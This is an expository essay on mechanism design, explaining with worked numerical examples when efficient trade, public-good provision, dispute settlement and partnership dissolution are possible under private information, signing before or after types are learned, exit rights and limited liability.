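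Before the traders know their types, each expects $17.50, the average of a $37.50 gain and a $2.50 loss. Together they get the full $35, compared with $33.33 under the best voluntary plan. If all worthwhile sales take place, the strong type must lose at least $2.50, because a weak trader must expect at least $40 more than a strong one and their two payoffs add up to $35.

An outsider would have to contribute $5 per encounter to get informed traders to trade efficiently. That would cover the strong types' losses and give the weak types the equal increase they would then need to stay honest.

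### The general result and its conditions

The theorem of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet applies to any number of people choosing among any set of alternatives. The group picks the alternative with the highest total reported value. Let g(i) be the total value that the other members can expect from the decision, given person i's report. Person i receives g(i), and the other n − 1 members each pay an equal share of it. The payments sum to zero because every amount that one person receives comes from the rest.

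Because of the payment, a person considering a false report weighs its effect on his own payoff and, through g(i), its expected effect on everyone else's. His report does not change what he pays toward the others' sums. He therefore wants the decision that is best for the whole group, and the rule picks that decision if he tells the truth. If the decision creates an expected surplus over the status quo, flat side payments can divide it so that everyone gains on average and is willing to sign.

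The result depends on several conditions:

- Everyone values an extra dollar equally whatever the outcome, and has the money to pay what the rule demands.
- Each person's payoff from a decision depends only on their own type.
- Learning one's own type reveals nothing about anyone else's.
- Everyone agrees on the odds of each type, and the rule uses those odds to set the payments.
- Participants do not coordinate their reports.
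- Nobody can leave after learning their type.

The condition on money also affects the impossibility theorem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* examines traders whose valuation of the object depends on how much money they have. Efficient trade can then be possible even if participation is voluntary. The mechanism uses a lottery to decide who gets the object when the two values are nearly equal, because these close pairs cause the impossibility in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting.

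The result also holds under weaker conditions than independence. When each person has a finite number of types, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that honesty, efficiency and a balanced budget are compatible under many kinds of correlated beliefs.

Signing early can be unnecessary when people's types are correlated. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, study groups in which each person's type gives some clue to the others' types. The mechanism can then offer each person a bet on the others' reports that, on average, breaks even for someone who reports honestly and loses money for someone who doesn't. With at least three people, and provided that nobody has more possible types than there are combinations of the others' types, this works for almost any probability distribution over types. The group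 can then make efficient decisions and balance its budget, and members will take part voluntarily even after learning their types. When the correlation is weak, the bets have to be large, which is a problem for anyone with limited money.

Collusion is a danger mainly in groups of three or more. Two traders cannot gain jointly by coordinating their lies, because honest reports already give them the largest possible total and no money leaves the pair. In a larger group, two members can gain at the expense of the rest, because the honesty condition rules out only lies that one person tells alone.

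When d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published their result, they did not know how often informed participants would accept such a rule. They gave an example in which a player gets 30 from the group's decision and must then pay 43, and wrote that it was difficult even to conjecture whether each type could break even on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite answered the question for trade four years later.

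### Paying for things that everyone uses

The same argument applies to public goods. Suppose two neighbors are considering a path that would cost 1 to build, and each one's value for it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The path is worth building when their values add up to more than 1. If the first neighbor, with value a, pays the builder, her net cost is 1 − a, so the path is worth building when the second neighbor's value is higher than 1 − a.

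This is the trading problem again, with 1 − a in place of the seller's value. Building the path only when it is worthwhile creates an average surplus of 1/6, but voluntary participation leaves the neighbors 1/6 short. If they agree before they know their values, the second neighbor can pay the first 1/4 + (b² − (1 − a)²)/2, and they will build the path whenever it is worthwhile. A neighbor who then learns they have no use for the path expects to lose 1/12.

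An example from Rasmusen shows why the payments should be based on expected values. Five householders value a streetlight at 10, 30, 30, 30 and 80, and it costs 100. One possible tax charges each householder 100 minus the total value the others report. Honesty is then a best choice whatever the others do, which is a stronger guarantee than the expected-externality payment offers. But the mayor would have to pay the householders a total of 220, plus 100 for the light. Payments based on expected values balance the budget, but whether honesty is a best choice then depends on the other householders being honest and on the probabilities of their possible values.

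Early agreement matters more as the group grows. Kosenok and Severinov cite a theorem by Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) that the chance of providing a public good voluntarily falls toward zero as the number of people rises. In a large group, one person's report rarely changes the decision. Someone who claims not to need a bridge will almost certainly get it anyway if the others pay, so a voluntary scheme can collect very little from anyone. If the members sign before they know how much they will use the bridge, the scheme can charge even those who turn out not to need it.

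Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, asks whether people would want to give up their veto in this way. He imagines citizens who do not yet know how often they will cross a bridge. They can require that the project benefit each of them on average, or that it benefit each of them even after they learn how often they will cross. If the planner acts in their interest, they choose the weaker requirement, and those who rarely cross sometimes have to pay for a bridge they hardly need. If the planner wants to keep the surplus, they choose the stronger one. With the power to compel payment, such a planner would still build the efficient amount but would leave the citizens none of the surplus, whereas a veto protects their information rents. Citizens also want the veto when the government hands the project to a profit-maximizing firm.

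Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis of brokers allows the same comparison for the two traders with uniform values. If the traders can refuse the broker after learning their values, he maximizes his profit by arranging a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. On average, he earns 1/24 and the traders together keep 1/24. If he signs them up before they learn their values, he can arrange every worthwhile sale and take the entire surplus by charging each trader an entry fee of 1/12. Signing early therefore benefits the traders only if they have some say over the flat payments.

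### Agreeing in advance not to fight

In the general model of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, the status quo is whatever happens without an agreement, which could be a lawsuit or a war. Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 12. Each party is strong or weak with equal probability, and only that party knows which. A strong party beats a weak one 80% of the time, and evenly matched parties each win half the time. A strong party expects 53 from fighting and a weak one 23, for an average of 38.

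Before they know their strength, both parties would sign a contract to divide the prize equally, with 50 for each. Neither would have to report its strength, because the best decision is the same whatever their strengths. This makes peace easier to arrange than trade, where the parties have to find out who values the object more.

Parties that already know their own strength cannot agree to a deal that always avoids fighting. If they never fight, strength has no effect on how much a party values its share, so every party would claim to be whichever type received more. Both types must therefore expect the same share. A strong party will not accept less than 53, so each party must expect at least 53, and together they need at least 106 when there is only 100 to divide.

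The best the parties can do voluntarily is to keep some risk of war. Two weak parties split the prize equally, a strong party gets 64 against a weak one, and two strong parties fight two times out of three. A weak party that posed as strong would risk fighting a stronger opponent, and this risk is just enough to keep it honest. Canceled sales serve the same purpose in trade. The parties fight in one encounter out of six and get 48 each on average.

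The analogy with trade is weaker on two points, the first of which is enforcement. A seller who regrets signing can only keep the object, and a court may order him to hand it over. A strong party that regrets signing expects 53 from a fight and 50 from the agreement, so it will honor the agreement only if some outside power can stop it from fighting or penalize it by at least 3 for doing so. States often have no such power above them, while two companies in a contract dispute usually do.

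The other condition is that each party's payoff depends only on its own type. Fighting breaks this condition because the result depends on both parties' strength. This doesn't matter if fighting is always wasteful, because the efficient outcome then doesn't depend on who would win. It would matter if some fights were worth having, for instance if a court case would settle a point of law for many others. The parties would then have to report how strong their cases were, and the expected-externality payment does not guarantee honest reports when one side's strength affects the other's payoff.

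## How much ignorance at signing is enough

Efficient trade becomes possible when both traders sign before they know their values. In many deals, only one of them lacks this knowledge at signing. *Pricing Novel Goods* (Giovannoni and Hinnosaar, 2024) gives the example of a plumber who cannot know what a repair will cost before finding the fault, and a customer who already knows what it is worth to him. In other deals, both sides have a rough idea of their values when they sign and learn the details later.

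### When only the seller is ignorant

Suppose again that both values are uniform between 0 and 1. Each trader's average information rent is 1/6, and together these rents exceed the surplus from efficient trade by 1/6. The rule has to recover this difference through flat entry fees.

A buyer who knows his value is 0 cannot gain from trade, so he will refuse any fee. Buyers with higher values would pay a fee, but they could avoid it by claiming a value of 0, so informed buyers pay nothing. A seller who does not yet know his cost will pay up to his average rent of 1/6, which is exactly enough to cover the shortfall.

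Efficient trade is therefore barely feasible with one ignorant party, because the buyer takes the entire expected surplus and the seller's expected payoff is zero. Once the seller learns his cost, it ranges from a gain of 1/3 if the cost is 0 to a loss of 1/6 if the cost is 1.

The margin is this small because the least eager buyer can never gain from trade. If the buyer's value instead ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, the least eager buyer would expect to gain 0.125 from efficient trade and would pay up to that much to take part. The seller could then expect up to 0.125 of a surplus of about 0.52. With Myerson's two types, the seller could expect up to $15 of the $35.

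Giovannoni and Hinnosaar's seller hears the buyer's report before she gives her own, so she is tempted to overstate her cost. They remove the temptation with a two-part payment. The buyer chooses any price p, and the seller immediately pays him a subsidy, which is p²/2 in the uniform example. When she learns her cost, she decides whether to deliver at p. She gains nothing by lying, since she delivers whenever her cost is below p. A buyer with value b who chooses p expects bp − p²/2, which is highest when he names his true value. The seller's expected profit on the delivery is also p²/2, so after the subsidy her expected profit is zero at any price.

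Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap (2026), in *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade*, reach the same division in a different way. The seller first signs a public contract with a third party, such as a licensor, and the buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the efficient version, the third party matches any price the seller accepts. The buyer offers half his value, so the seller receives the full value if she accepts, and she accepts whenever her cost is below that. The third party recovers its average payment of 1/6 through a fixed fee.

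Their uniform example also shows what the seller would choose if the contract were up to her:

| Arrangement | A sale happens when | Buyer expects | Seller and third party expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The seller's cost is below half the buyer's value | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| Contract best for the seller | The cost is below twice the buyer's value, minus 1 | 1/24 | 1/12 |
| Contract best for the buyer | The cost is below the buyer's value | 1/6 | 0 |

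A seller who can expect 1/24 without a contract has no reason to sign the efficient one. Basford and colleagues accept that a seller and a self-interested third party would not willingly sign it, and suggest that a government agency might impose such terms through a license. Feasibility here means only that the seller does no worse than she would with no trade. One-sided ignorance is not enough if she can instead wait, learn her cost and then bargain.

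### When each side knows which half it is in

Suppose each trader knows at signing only whether their value is above or below 1/2. They report this when they sign, and report the exact value once they learn it. Each trader must be willing to sign given what they know at signing. The calculation below is for the buyer, and the seller's is the same with low costs in place of high values.

A buyer in the low half has an average rent of 1/24, so he will pay an entry fee of up to 1/24. If every trader paid 1/24, the pair would contribute 1/12, half of the 1/6 that the rule has to recover.

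A buyer in the high half has an average rent of 7/24 and could afford much more than the low half's fee. He might claim to be in the low half to get that lower fee, but the mechanism can then reject any later report above 1/2. A buyer with value b who made this false claim would have to report 1/2 and would get the object with probability 1/2 instead of b. That costs him (b − 1/2)²/2, which averages 1/24 over the high half. The mechanism can therefore charge the high half up to 1/24 more than the low half, for a fee of 1/12. Buyers in the low half have no reason to claim to be in the high half, since they would pay the higher fee and then have to overstate their value.

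The two fees average 1/16 per trader, or 1/8 for the pair, so efficient trade still needs a subsidy of 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24. This is a quarter of what fully informed traders need.

The surcharge works only because the buyer chooses before he knows his exact value. A buyer whose value turns out to be just above 1/2 would have lost almost nothing by claiming the low half, so he will regret paying the 1/24 surcharge.

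The same accounting covers the mixed cases:

| What the two traders know at signing | Most they will pay in fees | Compared with the 1/6 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows anything | 1/3 | 1/6 to spare |
| One knows nothing, the other knows their half | 11/48 | 1/16 to spare |
| One knows nothing, the other knows their exact value | 1/6 | Exactly enough |
| Both know their half | 1/8 | 1/24 short |
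| One knows their half, the other their exact value | 1/16 | 5/48 short |
| Both know their exact value | 0 | 1/6 short |

Both traders can have some partial knowledge and still agree to trade efficiently. If the dividing line is at t instead of 1/2, the same steps give an average fee of (t² + (1 − t)³)/6 per trader. The two fees cover the shortfall when t is below about 0.24 or above about 0.68. Efficient trade is therefore still possible when traders know only whether they are among the least eager fifth. A line near the middle is close to the worst case, because traders then learn a lot whichever side of it they are on.

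### Reporting in two steps

Economists call this method of asking for information as it arrives *sequential screening*. *The Benefits of Sequential Screening* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2011) describes how it usually works when a buyer hires a supplier who has only a forecast of his costs. The buyer offers a menu of option contracts, each with an upfront payment from one side to the other and a price at which the supplier may later choose to deliver. A supplier who expects low costs is more likely to deliver, so he values a high delivery price more and will pay more upfront for it.

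The two-step procedure helps the buyer because it is easier to keep a supplier honest about his forecast before he knows his final cost, and because the supplier has to break even only on average given that forecast. Krähmer and Strausz show that the entire benefit in their model depends on the supplier having to break even only on average. If he can quit after learning his cost, the buyer does equally well with a single contract that ignores the forecast.

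Their proof assumes that every final cost remains possible whatever the forecast. If someone already knows which half of the range their cost is in, that assumption fails, and the result can fail too. Heumann (2020), in *Supplement to "Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint"*, considers a seller with no costs and a buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. The best single price is 1/2, which earns the seller 1/4 on average. If the buyer first learns only which half his value is in, the seller can offer him a choice between buying at 1/2 and entering a lottery for the right to buy at 1/4 once he knows his exact value.

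High-half buyers expect a gain of 1/4 from the sure purchase, and they prefer it to the lottery if the odds of winning are no better than even. Low-half buyers take the lottery, and those with values above 1/4 buy if they win. At even odds, the seller earns 9/32 instead of 1/4, although no buyer pays more than the object is worth to him. High-half buyers with values close to 1/2 would have preferred the lottery, but they learn this only after they have committed.

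### Paying to find out before signing

So far the traders' knowledge at signing has been fixed. In practice, a party that receives an early offer can often investigate before replying.

In the efficient contract for Myerson's two types, a strong trader expects to lose $2.50. A seller who secretly has the object appraised before signing can refuse to sign if he learns he is strong. This saves him $2.50 half the time, so he would pay up to $1.25 for the appraisal. If he refuses, the traders miss a sale worth $20 whenever the buyer is weak. On average, the appraisal costs the buyer $6.25. The seller has no other use for it, because he will learn his value before he has to report it anyway.

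One remedy is to shift the loss to the party less able to investigate. If only the seller can get an appraisal, the buyer can pay him $2.50 for signing. A strong seller then expects to break even, so he gains nothing from an appraisal. But the strong types must lose at least $5 between them, so the contract cannot protect both. It can deter both traders from investigating only if their appraisals would cost at least $2.50 in total.

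A party with the power to write the contract has other remedies. *Contracts and productive information gathering* (Crémer, Khalil and Rochet, 1997) studies a supplier who must pay to learn his costs, and finds that the buyer's best contract encourages or discourages him from investigating, depending on how much it costs to investigate. *Randomization in Contracts with Endogenous Information* (Terstiege, 2011) restates the conditions for discouraging him and gives a numerical example. The supplier's cost per unit is 1 or 5, with equal probability, and q units are worth √q to the buyer. If the supplier doesn't investigate, the ideal order is 1/36 of a unit for a payment of 1/12. He gains 1/18 if his cost is low and loses 1/18 if it is high.

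Checking in advance would save the supplier 1/18 half the time, so it is worth 1/36, or about 0.028. If checking costs more than that, the buyer can place the ideal order and keep the whole surplus. If it costs between 0.01 and 0.028, she cuts the order until the supplier's possible loss is too small to justify checking. Below 0.01, she stops cutting the order and leaves him a share of the surplus instead.

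Terstiege lets the supplier investigate after signing, which can be useful because the buyer can then adjust her order to the true cost. But a supplier who knows he will have to investigate anyway loses nothing by doing it before signing, and can then refuse the contract if the news is bad. Terstiege solves this by having the contract require an investigation only with some probability. In the example, an investigation costs 1/18 and the contract requires one 73.5% of the time. A supplier who investigates early may waste his money, and that risk is just enough to deter him. The buyer earns about 0.091, roughly 10% more than under any contract that doesn't randomize.

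A buyer sometimes gains by encouraging the supplier to investigate his costs before signing, even when he will later learn them for free. *Precontractual Investigation and Sequential Screening* (Terstiege, 2013) shows that this depends on how much the investigation reveals. If it reveals everything, the buyer should never encourage it, because she could offer the same terms after the supplier has learned his costs for free, and he would make the same choices without the expense. If it gives only a forecast and is cheap enough, she should encourage it and offer different terms for different forecasts. The supplier then has to choose among the terms while he is still uncertain, which makes it easier to get him to report truthfully. Only the buyer gains, since the investigation still wastes resources.

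A contract cannot deter an investigation that has already taken place. In *Strategic Information Gathering Before a Contract is Offered* (Crémer, Khalil and Rochet, 1996), the supplier can investigate before he sees any offer. If the buyer assumed he was ignorant, she would offer terms that make investigating worthwhile. If she assumed he was informed, she would leave him enough profit that he need not have investigated. The supplier therefore typically chooses at random whether to investigate, and the buyer offers one contract for informed suppliers and another for ignorant ones. In the journal version (Crémer, Khalil and Rochet, 1998), the supplier randomizes when the cost of investigating is neither very high nor very low.

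Hoppe and Schmitz provide some evidence that people behave as these models predict. In *Gathering Information Before Signing a Contract*, they report an experiment with 508 participants in which theory was a useful guide to the relative size of the offers and to decisions about gathering information. Schmitz finds that the expected total surplus can be smaller when buyers can prove what they have learned than when they cannot, even though buyers with proof have fewer ways to mislead, since they can hide it but cannot invent it.

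### What an eager proposal reveals

A party that might already have investigated also has to consider what the other side will infer from its proposal. In the earlier example of two parties disputing a prize worth 100, an equal split gives each 50, while a strong party expects 53 from fighting and a weak one 23. A party that knows it is weak will therefore be eager to sign, and one that knows it is strong will not propose the split.

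Suppose the other side does not know its own strength. It expects 38 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength, so it would gladly accept 50. If it knows the opponent is weak, it expects 53 and should refuse. A proposal that clearly comes from an informed party therefore fails, because it signals that the proposer is weak.

Mild suspicion does not have this effect. An ignorant party would also propose the split, so the recipient can't be sure that the proposer knows it is weak. The recipient should refuse only if it believes the proposer is at least 90% likely to be weak. Since half of ignorant proposers are weak, it reaches that level only if it thought, before the proposal, that there was at least an 8/9 chance that the proposer already knew its own strength.

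In trade, an eager proposal affects the price more than it affects whether the parties trade. A seller who knows that he is in a weak position prefers the efficient contract to the best voluntary plan. If his proposal leads the buyer to conclude that the object is worth nothing to him, she would still gain from the contract, but she would gain more by rejecting it and offering him a dollar.

Being informed can therefore hurt the party that proposes the terms. *Information Gathering by a Principal* (Nosal, 2003) models a proposer who chooses how much to learn before contracting, and finds that good information has indirect strategic disadvantages in addition to its price. A proposal is least suspicious when the proposer would have made it whatever they knew, as when a law firm puts the same exit clause in every partnership agreement it drafts.

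## Limits on losses, rights to leave and early ownership shares

A trader who signs before learning his value accepts that he may turn out to be a type that loses. Those losses fund the rewards that lead other types to report honestly, so the contract fails if the losing trader has no money or is free to leave. Risk-averse traders also want insurance against their own types, but full insurance leaves them no reason to tell the truth. When the problem is that traders can leave, they can often avoid it by dividing ownership before they learn their values and keeping the later trade voluntary.

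### Losses that nobody can collect

Under the expected-externality contract for the uniform example, roughly 72% of encounters leave one of the traders worse off than if they had never met. In about 37% of encounters, the buyer owes money without getting the object, and in another 13%, the seller keeps the object but owes the buyer money. In about 18%, the seller has to sell the object for less than it is worth to him, and in about 4%, the buyer pays more than it is worth to him.

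A court can make a penniless seller hand over the object, but it cannot collect money from a penniless buyer. Suppose that neither trader can be made to bear any loss. Each type must then at least break even in every encounter, and therefore also on average once he knows his value. This requirement is at least as strict as the interim participation constraint, so the traders can do no better than if they had signed after learning their values. They can do equally well by naming prices simultaneously, which never forces anyone to trade at a loss and already achieves the best voluntary result. Signing early therefore gains them nothing, and their average joint gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64.

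Krähmer and Strausz attribute the original observation to Sappington (1983), who studied contracts with a single informed party. If that party learns his information after signing but cannot sustain a loss, the best contract is the same as if he had known it before signing. Rasmusen's worker, for example, would regain his full information rent.

Trade can be more efficient if traders can afford even small losses. In Myerson's two-type example, fully efficient trade requires a strong trader to lose $5 on each deal with a weak one. If strong traders can afford to lose only $2, the weak trader's profit on such a deal can rise from $20 to $22. The mediator then has to call off about one in nine of these deals, compared with one in six when strong traders cannot lose anything.

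### Leaving after learning one's type

A right to leave has a similar effect. If both traders can cancel the contract after learning their values, each will stay only if he expects to gain. For every type to stay, the rule must satisfy the interim participation constraint, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies as if the traders had never signed.

Rights to leave a contract are common. Krähmer and Strausz point out that employees can usually quit at will, and that a contract that inflicts losses on a limited-liability company may put it out of business before it finishes the work. When they wrote, German law gave mail-order customers 14 days to return a purchase for a full refund. Compte and Jehiel note in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* that often only one side has the right to leave. Most labor contracts let the employee leave, while employers face limits on replacing employees.

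If only the buyer can leave, the traders are in the same position as an informed buyer and an uninformed seller, so in the uniform example efficient trade is only just feasible.

The damage also depends on what a party keeps when it leaves. *The Effect of Exit Rights on Cost-based Procurement Contracts* (Andrade, Castro-Pires and Moreira, 2023) models a public agency that hires a firm for a project. The firm has a private estimate of its costs when it signs, learns the true cost later, and can then leave. If leaving costs the firm little, the agency does best to ignore the estimate and pay according to the final cost. If leaving costs the firm enough, the exit right stops mattering, and under a regularity condition the agency offers different terms for different estimates.

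Competition between firms makes an easy exit more expensive for the agency. Any firm can submit the most optimistic estimate, win the project and leave if costs turn out to be high. To prevent this, the agency has to leave every bidder some profit, and the total profit grows without limit as more firms bid. If leaving is costly enough, the agency can punish firms whose estimates were too low. When many firms bid, it can then get them to reveal their estimates while leaving them almost no profit.

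Andrade and colleagues suggest that cost overruns may occur partly because agencies underestimate the value of leaving. They cite a study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, which found that 86% of the projects cost more than originally estimated. That pattern is consistent with their model, but optimism or political pressure could also produce it. One possible remedy is a performance bond, which the firm pays at signing and gets back when it completes the project. This works only for firms with enough cash to post the bond.

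### Leaving after seeing the outcome

A party is even harder to bind if she can wait for the outcome before deciding whether to leave. In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel study parties who divide a sum of known size, where each privately knows what she would get without an agreement. Each can veto any result and take her outside option instead, and no outsider adds money. Some worthwhile agreements must then fail, however the outside options are correlated.

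Correlation between people's private information would normally help deter lying, because the mechanism could offer each person a bet on the others' reports that only a liar expects to lose. Suppose the bet is for $10, and an honest person wins half the time while a liar wins 30% of the time. The honest person expects to break even and the liar expects to lose $4. But if losers can leave without paying, the liar expects to gain $3, and nobody funds the winnings.

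A veto is stricter than a guarantee that honest parties will never regret taking part. Galavotti, Muto and Oyama (2008), in *On Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Ex Post Individual Rationality*, explain that the right to quit also changes the honesty constraints. A mechanism often discourages lying by giving liars a bad result some of the time, but someone who can quit after lying can avoid that result.

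Despite their drawbacks, exit rights can be worth keeping when a party can't be sure who will design the mechanism. Grüner (2023), in *Freedom*, compares a right to refuse the mechanism with leaving the choice of mechanism to a randomly selected planner or to the electorate, and finds that the right to refuse can produce higher expected welfare.

### Insurance and honesty

Suppose Rasmusen's worker is risk-averse. He would like the same payoff in good and bad conditions, and an employer who cares only about averages would provide it in return for a lower average wage. But if both payoffs were the same, the worker would report bad conditions every time, because in good conditions he could meet the lower target with a third of the effort.

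In the example, the worker's cost is the square of his effort. If the target in bad conditions is q, a worker in good conditions can meet it with effort q/3, so he saves q² − (q/3)² by claiming that conditions are bad. To remove the incentive to lie, his payoff has to be (8/9)q² higher in good conditions than in bad ones. At the efficient target of 0.5, the gap is about 0.22.

The employer can narrow the gap by lowering the target in bad conditions. A cut from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the surplus in those conditions only from 0.25 to 0.24, but it shrinks the gap from 0.22 to 0.14. Removing the gap would require a target of zero, which would sacrifice all of the 0.25. Some cut is worthwhile for any risk-averse worker, because the first small cuts lose almost no surplus. As the target nears zero, the worker faces hardly any risk, so further cuts lose more surplus than the added insurance is worth.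 The best contract therefore provides partial insurance and accepts some lost output. It is incentive-efficient, but it falls short of what the two could achieve if the employer could observe the conditions.

Trade involves the same conflict. In the uniform example, if trade is efficient and reports are honest, a risk-neutral buyer with value 1 must have an expected payoff 1/2 higher than a buyer with value 0. Equalizing their payoffs would require never selling to the buyer.

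Risk aversion can occasionally make honesty more attractive, because lying is often riskier. Under the split-the-difference plan, a weak seller who tells the truth gains $10 or $50, while one who poses as strong gains either nothing or $90. If his utility is the square root of his money, he prefers to be honest when he starts with nothing, but does better by lying if he starts with even $1.

### Decisions without payments

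Some parties have no means of paying each other or are not allowed to do so. Suppose two partners must choose a single number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a joint budget to spend on research. Each has a private ideal point and loses the square of the distance from it to the decision. The best decision for the pair is the average of the two ideals. But if they average their reports, a partner with an ideal of 0.6 who expects the other to report 0.5 will report 0.7 to bring the average to 0.6. An expected-externality payment would charge the partner for this exaggeration, but it requires money.

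Carrasco and Fuchs (2008) find the best rule among those that use no payments and in which a higher report never lowers the decision. Each partner says whether their ideal decision lies to the left or right of the midpoint of the range. If they agree, they discard the other half and repeat the question on the remaining half. If they disagree, they adopt the current midpoint. Partners with ideals of 0.3 and 0.4 would both answer left at 0.5 and right at 0.25, then disagree at 0.375 and settle there, slightly above their average of 0.35.

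If the ideals are uniformly distributed, this procedure achieves 6/7 of the improvement that honest averaging would bring over a fixed choice of 0.5. The partners can commit to the procedure in advance, but doing so cannot recover the remaining 1/7.

### Dividing ownership before values are known

Traders who have money but cannot give up their right to leave can instead decide early who owns what, then bargain voluntarily once they know their values. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows that efficient trade is often possible when each party already owns part of the asset.

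Two partners own an asset, and their values for the whole asset are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first owns a share r₁ and the second owns r₂ = 1 − r₁. They want to dissolve the partnership so that whoever values the asset more ends up with all of it. A partner with value v and share r can refuse and keep their share, which is worth rv to them.

Under efficient dissolution, this partner gets the asset with probability v. For him to report honestly, his expected payoff U(v) must therefore rise at the rate v, as the buyer's did in the earlier proof. The value of keeping his share rises at the rate r. His gain from taking part, U(v) − rv, falls until v reaches r and rises afterwards, so a partner with v = r is the hardest to satisfy. On average, he ends up with the share he started with, so he has no incentive to overstate his value as a seller would or understate it as a buyer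 would.

Since U(v) = U(r) + (v² − r²)/2, a partner's average payoff over all values is U(r) + 1/6 − r²/2. The asset always goes to the partner with the higher value, which averages 2/3, and no money enters or leaves. Adding the two partners' averages gives

2/3 = U₁(r₁) + U₂(r₂) + 1/3 − (r₁² + r₂²)/2.

Each hardest-to-satisfy partner must receive at least the value of his share, which is r × r. Substituting r₁² and r₂² for the two payoffs gives the condition

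r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3.

Because the shares add up to 1, each partner must own between about 21% and 79%. If both shares are in this range, a flat payment from one partner to the other can make both willing to take part, whatever their types. With a single owner, the squares of the shares sum to 1 and the partners are 1/6 short, the same shortfall as between a buyer and a seller. With equal shares, they have a surplus of 1/12.

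Cramton and colleagues prove that equal partners can always dissolve their partnership efficiently if their values come from the same distribution, but that efficient dissolution is impossible when one partner owns everything. Efficient dissolution becomes easier with more partners. With uniform values, it is possible for 58% of the ways to divide ownership between two partners, 93% among four and 99% among six.

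### Which buyout rule the partners use

Many two-person partnerships have a clause under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Cramton and colleagues point out that this clause is not efficient. With equal shares and values uniform between 0 and 1, a partner whose value is v does best by naming v/2 + 1/4, which is closer to 1/2 than v is. The asset goes to the wrong partner one time in eight, but this loses only about 6% of the possible gain because the two values are usually close in those cases.

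A sealed-bid auction does better. The higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other partner half of a price set by the two bids. For equal partners this is efficient whatever the distribution of their values, so they can write the rule into their agreement without knowing that distribution. With uniform values, it still works as long as neither partner owns more than 57.7%. Beyond that, they need side payments that depend on the distribution.

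Galavotti and colleagues show that equal partners can avoid regret even after they know the result. Their rule for two partners sets a price for the whole asset that always lies between their two values, and the winner pays the loser half that price. If values are uniformly distributed and the partners' values are 0.3 and 0.5, the price is 0.42. The winner pays the loser 0.21 for a half share worth 0.15 to the loser and 0.25 to the winner. Under the expected-externality payment, the loser would have received only 0.08 and wished he had refused.

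The rule works for any distribution of private values, and also when good news for one partner is bad news for the other. But if good news for one is good news for both, efficient dissolution may be impossible even with equal shares.

### Selling half the object at signing

A buyer and a seller can become partners before either knows his value. Suppose the seller sells the buyer a half share in the object for 1/4, and they dissolve the partnership with Galavotti and colleagues' rule once they learn their values. Each expects to get 1/3 from the dissolution. The seller's expected total is 1/3 + 1/4, which is 1/12 more than the 1/2 he could expect from keeping the object. The buyer's is 1/3 − 1/4, also a gain of 1/12. Together they gain the whole surplus of 1/6, as they do under the expected-externality contract.

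The losses are also the same, but their timing differs. A buyer who learns that his value is 0 has already paid 0.25 for a half share that he expects to sell for 1/6, so he is still 1/12 worse off on average. But he paid willingly, before he learned his value, and from then on he gains by taking part.

| | Contract for the later trade | Half share sold at signing |
|---|---|---|
| **What the traders fix early** | The trading rule and all its payments | Ownership and the price of the half share |
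| **Types who would rather leave once informed** | About two-fifths on each side | None |
| **Average joint gain if nobody can leave** | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **Average joint gain if both can leave once informed** | 9/64 at most | 1/6 |
| **Cash needed** | Up to 1/4 even when there is no sale | 1/4 at signing, then the price of the other half share |
| **What a court must enforce** | Payments and deliveries by unwilling parties | Ownership and any buyout both accept |

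Selling a share early requires much less commitment, but the buyer needs money sooner. *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents* finds that efficient dissolution is more likely to be possible when partners with little cash start with larger shares. A buyer with little cash would therefore do better to own more than half, but he also has to pay for the larger share.

### Choosing the starting point in general

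*A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) extends the idea beyond partnerships. It assumes that types are independent and, in the simplest case, that each party's payoff depends only on its own type. The parties agree early that a lottery will choose the outcome if later talks fail, with the same probabilities as under the efficient rule. Every type is then willing to take part in the efficient rule.

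A party can reproduce the lottery inside the mechanism by drawing a type at random, using the known odds, and reporting it as his own. The parties can set the flat payments so that each one's payment averages zero over his possible reports, and this random lie then gives him the same prospects as refusing. Reporting honestly is at least as good as any lie, so it is also at least as good as refusing.

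If a party's payoff from a larger share rises at least in proportion to the share, the parties can replace the lottery with fixed shares equal to the average efficient allocation. When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, efficient trade gives each trader the object half the time, so they should start with equal shares. If the buyer's value instead ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, efficient trade gives him the object seven times out of eight, so he should start with 7/8 of it. By the same method, the two neighbors considering a path could agree to let a coin toss decide whether to build it if they fail to reach a deal. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) also identifies property rights that make voluntary bargaining over public goods efficient.

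Cramton and colleagues' work began with a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to award cellular licenses by lottery. Until the draw, each of n applicants in effect owned 1/n of a license, and together they could have assigned it efficiently. They have to bargain before the draw because afterwards the winner is the sole owner, and the right to resell does not guarantee that the license reaches whoever values it most.

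*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining (2002)* shows a problem with fixed shares when a good is divisible and each extra unit is worth less to its owner than the last. Bargaining then tends to leave the parties too close to their starting shares, and with quadratic preferences no mechanism is fully efficient. Fixed shares are still attractive in this case, because a certain half is worth more than an even chance of all or nothing. A lottery for the whole good avoids the problem, but people may be reluctant to stake a business on a coin toss.

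### When ownership cannot be split

Giving the whole object to the right person at the start is sometimes enough for an efficient outcome. Myerson notes that if the buyer in his example initially owned the object, a fixed price of $50 that either party could refuse would always leave it with whoever values it most. The only worthwhile sale would then be from an owner who values the object at $20 to someone who values it at $80.

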